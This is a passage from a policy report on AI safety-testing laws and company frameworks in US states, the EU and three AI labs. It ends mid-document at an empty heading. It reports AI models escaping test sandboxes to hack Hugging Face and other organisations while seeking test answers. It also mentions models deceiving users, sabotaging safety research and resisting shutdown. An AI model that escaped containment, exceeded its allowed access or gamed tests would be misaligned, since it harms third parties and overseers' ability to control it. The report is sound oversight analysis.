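| What is tested | Whether the model could cause or enable critical harm | 2 | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses | 1 |
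| Who tests | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | 1 | The developer | 0 |
| What a bad result triggers | No release if the risk is unreasonable | 2 | Whatever the developer's framework provides | 1 |
| What happens to those who do not comply | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, after harm or an imminent threat | 2 | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 |

For the smallest company in the large-developer group, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

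### Enforcement in California in 2026

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without certain safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring extra protection at that level against a model that deceives its users or sabotages safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. But OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

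The dispute shows a weakness in letting a company write the rule that binds it, because the company can then also argue about what the rule meant. An outside auditor might have pointed out the ambiguity before the release.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and data. OpenAI had switched off their safety filters to measure how well they could hack, and the models were looking for the test answers. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

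OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. In August, in the last days of the legislative session, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still listed the reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to improve.

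The state did act on the hack. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued. He alleges that OpenAI breached the state's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance (*'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). He wants the court to impose civil penalties, order OpenAI to change its practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI responded that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

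California had both of these legal tools long before SB 53. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 itself. General law can therefore make up for some gaps in an evaluation duty, but it works slowly and after the harm has occurred.

### New York: signed, then rewritten

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Earlier drafts also required a third-party audit, which the final law omits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

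Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. Technology companies had "aggressively asserted their views" to her, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

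The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the article the legislature had passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the main changes. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. The law now defines a large developer by revenue above $500 million, as California's does, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

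New York kept some duties stricter than California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers pay fees that fund the oversight. The state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, can write regulations under the law and enforce it. With the fee income and the power to write rules, the department can fix some gaps without waiting for the legislature, though a later superintendent could use the same power to relax the rules.

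The audit may return under a 2026 bill in the New York State Senate, which would have a third party verify that a developer follows its own framework. The developer would choose and hire the verifier, as companies do under the September accord.

### Illinois restores the audit

Illinois modelled its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act largely on the California and New York laws, but included the audit requirement that both had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

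OpenAI backed the Illinois law, so the industry does not always resist audits. One reason may be that the auditor checks compliance with the law but cannot stop a release. Another may be that a company already paying for outside reviews loses little if its rivals have to do the same.

### Colorado: repealed before it started

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other necessities. It required organisations using a "high-risk" AI system to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, either themselves or through a contractor, but never required an outside audit. An employer that screened applicants with AI, for example, would have had to record the tool's purpose, its risks of discrimination, how well it performed and what the employer did to reduce those risks. Developers and users also had to take reasonable care to prevent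 discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite "reservations", and he and other state leaders soon called for changes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Efforts to rewrite the act in 2025 failed, and legislators instead delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, leaving its duties unchanged.

By spring 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had also gone to court against the act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that growing worries about overregulation led the state to set up a bipartisan committee. The legislature adopted the committee's recommendations in SB 26-189, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old act would have taken effect.

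Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. It drops the earlier act's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. Companies must still keep records, respect certain consumer rights and tell people about automated tools that materially influence important decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

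Under the new law, a rejected applicant is more likely to learn that software was used in the decision, but the employer no longer has to check whether the software treats groups of applicants differently. An applicant can't detect such a difference from a single decision.

### New York City: audits that few employers post

Outside audits have taken place under only one of these laws, New York City's Local Law 144. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023, six months later than planned.

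The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 105 of 300 women, the selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.7. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, unless someone brings a discrimination case.

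For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices, much as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score replaces human judgment, outweighs every other factor or overrules the human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. Fewer than one in twenty employers complied if all 391 used a covered tool, but half did if only 36 used one. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results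 decided the law didn't apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, could have demanded the missing information. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the department had mostly waited for complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

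This is drift, since the law's text did not change between the start of enforcement and the comptroller's audit, but much of the problem was there from the beginning. Complaints are a poor trigger for enforcement because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. Fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones also give a large employer little reason to come forward. Bank validation depended less on outsiders noticing a fault, because examiners could ask a bank for its list of models and check the reviews themselves.

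### Federal attempts to override state laws

Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict, and courts decide whether they conflict.

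The administration then tried other approaches, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override acts like Colorado's where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no such power.

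A June 2026 draft House bill would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, but its Democratic sponsor has since moved to let stricter state laws stand. By early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and no court had ruled on the administration's theory.

The campaign may still have influenced Colorado, which replaced its act while the lawsuits were pending. But Polis had wanted changes since 2024 and might have got them anyway. New York and Illinois signed AI safety laws after the order. A threat to sue seems to work best on a state whose leaders already doubt their own law.

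### When the duties weakened

| Stage | What weakened |
|---|---|
| Before enactment | Newsom vetoed SB 1047; California legislators cut the audit from SB 53; the audit in early drafts of the RAISE Act did not survive |
| Between enactment and the start date | New York removed the release ban and cut penalties; Colorado delayed its assessments, then repealed them; New York City put off enforcement |
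| After the start date | New York City barely enforced its audit law; the July 2026 hack fell outside SB 53's reporting duty |

The 2011 bank guidance lasted fifteen years before the agencies replaced it, but most of the cuts to state AI laws came before anyone had to comply. At that stage, companies already know what a new duty would cost them, but no auditors earn their living from it and no audit has found a fault. Banks' model-risk executives defended the guidance partly because they had built careers on it, while Colorado's impact assessments had no comparable defenders inside companies.

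A long wait before the start date also gives opponents time to weaken a law. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and legislators made no cuts in between. Colorado's act originally had a wait of about 20 months. But New York agreed on its cuts before Hochul signed, so a long wait did not cause them. Illinois's audits have a wait of nearly 18 months.

### Better laws or hollow ones

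Supporters of the shorter laws argue that legislators don't yet know enough to prescribe tests. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to avoid both the risk of entrenching bad rules by acting early and the risk of leaving people exposed by waiting. Under the law, developers disclose what they do, and the state uses that evidence to write better rules later. An audit requirement in 2026 might also have achieved little, because auditors had few agreed standards to apply. Similar laws in several states are cheaper to follow than conflicting ones.

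There is also the political argument that SB 1047, though stricter, protected nobody because Newsom vetoed it. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor to produce a "meaningful and impactful" bill that Newsom would sign.

Critics reply that the duties removed were the ones that could have changed a company's behaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires a company to do little more than adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new act repeals significant portions of the old one, and it has objected in particular to the loss of testing requirements.

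The case for SB 53 is stronger than the case for Colorado's rewrite. Outsiders can hold a company to its published framework, as the Midas Project tried to do within six weeks. Colorado dropped its assessments before seeing any, so nobody knows whether they would have caught discriminatory tools or only produced paperwork. SB 53's defenders rely on the evidence it will generate, but the law did not require a report on the hack that led the state to sue. Widening the definition of an incident would fix that with little burden on developers, and OpenAI has already asked for this change.

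Removing the release bans is harder to defend as a correction. Hochul fairly complained that the wording was vague, since the meaning of "unreasonable risk" is open to much dispute, but legislators could have defined the term more precisely. Legislators in both states left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model, and the Illinois audits will not change that.

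## The European Union's duty to evaluate general-purpose AI models

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has required companies that offer the most capable AI models in the EU to test them for dangers. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to fine companies that breach this duty and to take their models off the market. EU lawmakers delayed other large parts of the Act in July 2026 but left this duty almost unchanged.

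### What the Act requires

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 exceeds it.

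Under the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must do four things.

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and document the results. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
- Report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
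- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to do the testing, and it sets no level of risk at which a model fails.

### What the Code of Practice adds

A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice, currently Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

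Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. During development, it also runs lighter tests at points set in advance, such as after using a certain amount of computing power. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as companies do under California's SB 53, but they must give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

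The Code's most important addition is outside testing. Signatories must have "qualified independent external evaluators" assess their models for systemic risk, according to a Future of Life Institute summary (2025). The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, they might learn only that they couldn't get past the safeguards, not what the model could do for someone who did.

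A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first exception is sensible for a minor update but riskier for a new model, because the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and two models with equal scores may behave very differently. The second exception will matter most when evaluators are scarce. Banks ran short of validators as their models multiplied, and the same could easily happen with AI evaluators. The company also appoints the evaluator, so it can avoid strict ones.

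The drafters loosened the Code before they finished it. The Decoder reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and suggested the AI Office as a possible tester. Industry objected to later wording that gave evaluators very broad access and had companies report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate. The final Code calls for companies to assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner after events such as a serious incident or near miss. It still keeps outside testing in some form, whereas legislators in California and New York removed outside audits altogether.

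The Code also sets a shorter reporting deadline than the New York and California laws. Companies have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the AI Act deals with "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature in a medical device. Companies that build these systems will have to manage their risks and document how they work, and the organisations that use them ("deployers") will have duties too. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

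The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed the final version on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The first of the high-risk duties would otherwise have started six days later.

| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
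|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Evaluation of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The 16-month delay will have effects after it ends, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts a system already on sale when the duties start until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly may therefore never have to comply, unless a public authority uses it. The delay lets many more products qualify for this exemption, although AI products tend to change often.

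Lawmakers rolled back almost nothing already in force. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, concludes that they rolled back nothing, but they did soften one duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI and need only take measures to support their learning. Lawmakers also strengthened parts of the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent and giving the AI Office more power over products that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

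In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. They reasoned that the codes have "limited legal effect". The Code of Practice itself did not change, but the Commission lost one way of extending it to companies that refuse to sign.

### Why lawmakers spared the model duties

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready, which would have made compliance needlessly expensive. Neither problem affected the duties on model providers, because they had had the Code for a year and the Commission alone enforces the rules against them.

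The number of companies probably mattered too. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only a "small number" of providers. The high-risk duties affect far more companies, and lawmakers noted that most EU companies are small or medium-sized. Small firms' complaints helped bring about the Omnibus, much as community banks' complaints helped start the changes to US model-risk supervision.

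Most of the leading model providers are also American or Chinese, while many makers of high-risk products are European and employ European voters. According to Mondaq, a dispute over which products the Act should cover delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April. The final text moved machinery out of the Act's main rules and into a separate law, which is to contain similar requirements by August 2028.

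Timing also helped the model duties, which had already applied for almost a year. The high-risk duties had not yet started, and US states made most of their cuts at that same stage. The Commission drafted its proposal in November 2025, so the hacks that made AI models look more dangerous in the summer of 2026 can't explain the choice.

These explanations are hard to separate, but they lead to different predictions. If missing standards were the obstacle, the high-risk duties should start in December 2027 with the standards in place. If the main cause was pressure from many small firms, those firms will ask for another delay.

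### Enforcement since August 2026

For their first year, the duties on general-purpose models worked rather like bank guidance. Companies had to comply, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them, as Tech Policy Press pointed out. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that these powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information.

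The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The Commission's rules for its own tests are much stronger than the Code's rules for outside evaluators. They entered into force on 10 August, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the text. The Commission can demand a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code, and the same access as the company's employees. It can also make the company stop logging what the testers do, so the company can't learn which tests to prepare for.

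The Commission picks any outside experts it uses. When it judges their independence, it considers any contract they had with the provider, or another provider, in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings. These rules address the two main weaknesses of bank validation, because the tester doesn't depend on the company and the Commission can act on the result.

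The European Commission may not use these powers often, though. It calls technical talks with companies a "first tool of choice" and says it reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Talks can fix a problem faster than a legal case, but, like US bank examinations, they take place out of public view. If a company offers commitments during such talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That could fix problems quickly, or let a company settle by committing to little.

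Staff numbers also limit what the AI Office can do. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It also reported that large EU fines on American technology companies had annoyed Trump. The Commission therefore has a political reason to be cautious with the companies it most needs to supervise.

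The first real test came in October, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

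On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had asked about two known incidents within about ten weeks of gaining its powers, which was reasonably quick. But as of early December, it had not announced a fine on any model provider under these rules.

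### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Another clause generally excludes research, testing and development before release. On that reading, a company has no duties under Article 55 for a model it is still testing, even if the model escapes.

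There is a reasonable policy argument for this. The Act is supposed to encourage testing models for dangerous abilities, but companies might choose easier tests if every accident in a test could bring a fine.

The argument for the Commission starts from Article 55, which covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". If everything before release were exempt, that word would have little effect, because it would cover only the development that companies continue after release. Signatories of the Code have also agreed to assess risks during development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law.

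The general exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that reaches the internet and breaks into a real company is operating outside the laboratory, even if its developer never intended that. The exclusions end when a model goes on the market, so a company could hardly rely on them when testing a model it already sells.

The dispute affects whether companies have to test safely more than whether they have to test at all. The duty to evaluate applies from the day of release, so a company that released an untested model would be in breach immediately. But if the Commission loses, nothing in Article 55 would require a company to contain an unreleased model during a test. California's SB 53 has a similar gap.

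The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the companies' reading fits the definition better, so a court could decide either way. A win for the companies would be a case of drift, because the exclusions make most sense if a model becomes dangerous only once the public can use it, and AI agents that act on their own have made that assumption much weaker.

### How durable each part is

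The table scores the duty as written for a company that has signed the Code.

| Feature | The duty in late 2026 | Score | What could weaken it without a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 | A higher threshold |
| What is tested | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | 2 | A narrow reading of the Act, or weaker methods in a new code or standard |
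| Who tests | The provider and outside evaluators whom it appoints, with exceptions | 1 | A revised code, or wide use of the exceptions |
| What a bad result triggers | More safeguards and a new assessment; the Commission can restrict or recall the model | 2 | A Commission that chooses not to act |
| What happens to those who do not comply | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | 2 | Lenient settlements, or too few staff |

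The EU duty scores higher than any US duty in force on the consequences of a bad result, because no US duty lets a regulator take a model off the market for failing a test. The Act itself gives the Commission this power and the power to impose fines, so only Parliament and the Council together can remove them.

That is much better protection than the 2011 bank guidance had, but it is limited. Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the Omnibus less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. The need for both institutions to agree in public protects the model duties more than the time an amendment takes. If both want to weaken those duties, they can do so fairly quickly.

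The Commission can change the computing threshold itself, though either Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models using more than 10^25 operations, and many of those models will be far less capable than the best ones. Raising the threshold to exclude them could correct the rule rather than weaken oversight, as long as the Commission has another way to catch smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

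Outside evaluation is the least secure part because it depends on the Code. Companies may rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, whereas one that follows the Code is not. If the standard left out external evaluators, a company could stop using them and be in a stronger legal position than before, and the change wouldn't need a vote in Parliament.

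Enforcement could weaken even less noticeably through the EU's budget. The Omnibus added a sentence to the Act entitling the AI Office to "adequate resources", but made this entitlement subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. A few tight budgets could therefore leave the Commission with too few people to use its powers, even if the powers themselves stayed the same.

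## Safety tests that AI companies set for themselves

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both rely on safety frameworks that AI companies write themselves. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, before the law or the code existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, counts twelve companies that have published one.

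A company can revise its safety framework without anyone else's consent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all added risks to test for. But Anthropic has dropped its promise to hold back a model it can't make safe, and OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. Even so, in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model because of the results of the company's own tests.

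### How a framework works

A typical framework sets out a dangerous level of ability, a test for it, the safeguards needed for a model that reaches it, and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

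Before a major release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. The company decides in advance which scores suggest a model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If the group finds the model has crossed the threshold, staff must show that their safeguards work. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

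OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold covers unprecedented dangers, such as a model that can break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy in less than three years. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

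Anthropic's first big revision, in October 2024, loosened its testing rules. The company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often. But it now required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

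In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard so that it no longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. Anthropic first put its ASL-3 safeguards into use that month.

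The February 2026 rewrite changed much more. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. But it now lists stronger ones, such as protecting its models from the best-equipped state hackers, only as recommendations for the whole industry. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations.

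- Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk. It must then at least match their safeguards.

Most likely, only some rivals will be careful, and then neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause.

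Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic added reporting duties at the same time. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision that it defends largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already create. The Trust is a body of outside trustees who elect some of the directors.

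An outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that can automate AI research, though the trust can also request one. One way a model can meet that description is if AI doubles the pace of progress. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models advance by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this test measures the overall pace. If AI doubled researchers' output but other obstacles halved it, models would still advance by a factor of 9 a year and the model would not meet this test. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration, but the definition also postpones compulsory outside review.

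### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model rated above "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed the release of models with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The change is smaller than it seems because the old ratings measured risk after safeguards, while the new ones measure capability before safeguards.

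OpenAI also began to track AI self-improvement as a separate danger and required safeguards against models that act harmfully on their own. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research because it could not fully study them without classified information. It dropped persuasion because that did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new text clearly better than the old but "underspecified".

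The most contested addition allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. This last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk is also easier to meet once a rival has raised that risk, because OpenAI's own contribution then looks small by comparison.

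Most of Google DeepMind's changes to its framework since May 2024 have been additions. In February 2025 it added ways to deal with models that deceive their developers. That September it added the risks of harmful manipulation and of models resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In April 2026 it added capability levels that give earlier warning and raised its security standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that version an improvement but finds its new section on governance thin. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts similar ones, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

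### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A bank would have departed from the 2011 guidance if it had let its head of model development judge its validations. Kaplan had the competence and influence that effective challenge requires, but he was not separate enough from the people who build the models.

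Anthropic has some checks on those two executives. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a report concerns the officer, at least one board member receives it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust power to approve outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company.

OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is reasonable for small faults but could discourage the group from recommending that OpenAI cancel a release. At Google DeepMind, an internal body has to approve a written safety case before broad release. Google (2026) says its Launch Review forum approves model releases. This approval power is closer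 to a veto, but its value depends on who sits on the forum and whether their careers depend on the launch.

The table scores the frameworks as written.

| Feature | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Its own frontier models (1) | Its own frontier models (1) | Its own frontier models (1) | Its own frontier models (1) |
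| What is tested | Weapons and automated AI research (1) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated AI research (1) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement (1) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misbehaving AI (1) |
| Who tests | Staff, with outside advice (0) | Staff, with outside review of some reports (1) | Staff, with outsiders if the company sees a need (0) | Staff, with outsiders if the company sees a need (0) |
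| What a bad result triggers | No training or release without safeguards, unless rivals lack them (2) | A published assessment and a decision by two executives (1) | No release without sufficient safeguards, unless rivals lack them (2) | No broad release until an internal body approves (2) |
| What happens to those who do not comply | No outside penalty (0) | No outside penalty (0) | No outside penalty (0) | No outside penalty (0) |

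The law may not fill the gap in the last row. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but Anthropic addresses that law in a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaching the policy alone may therefore not break the law.

### When bad results changed decisions

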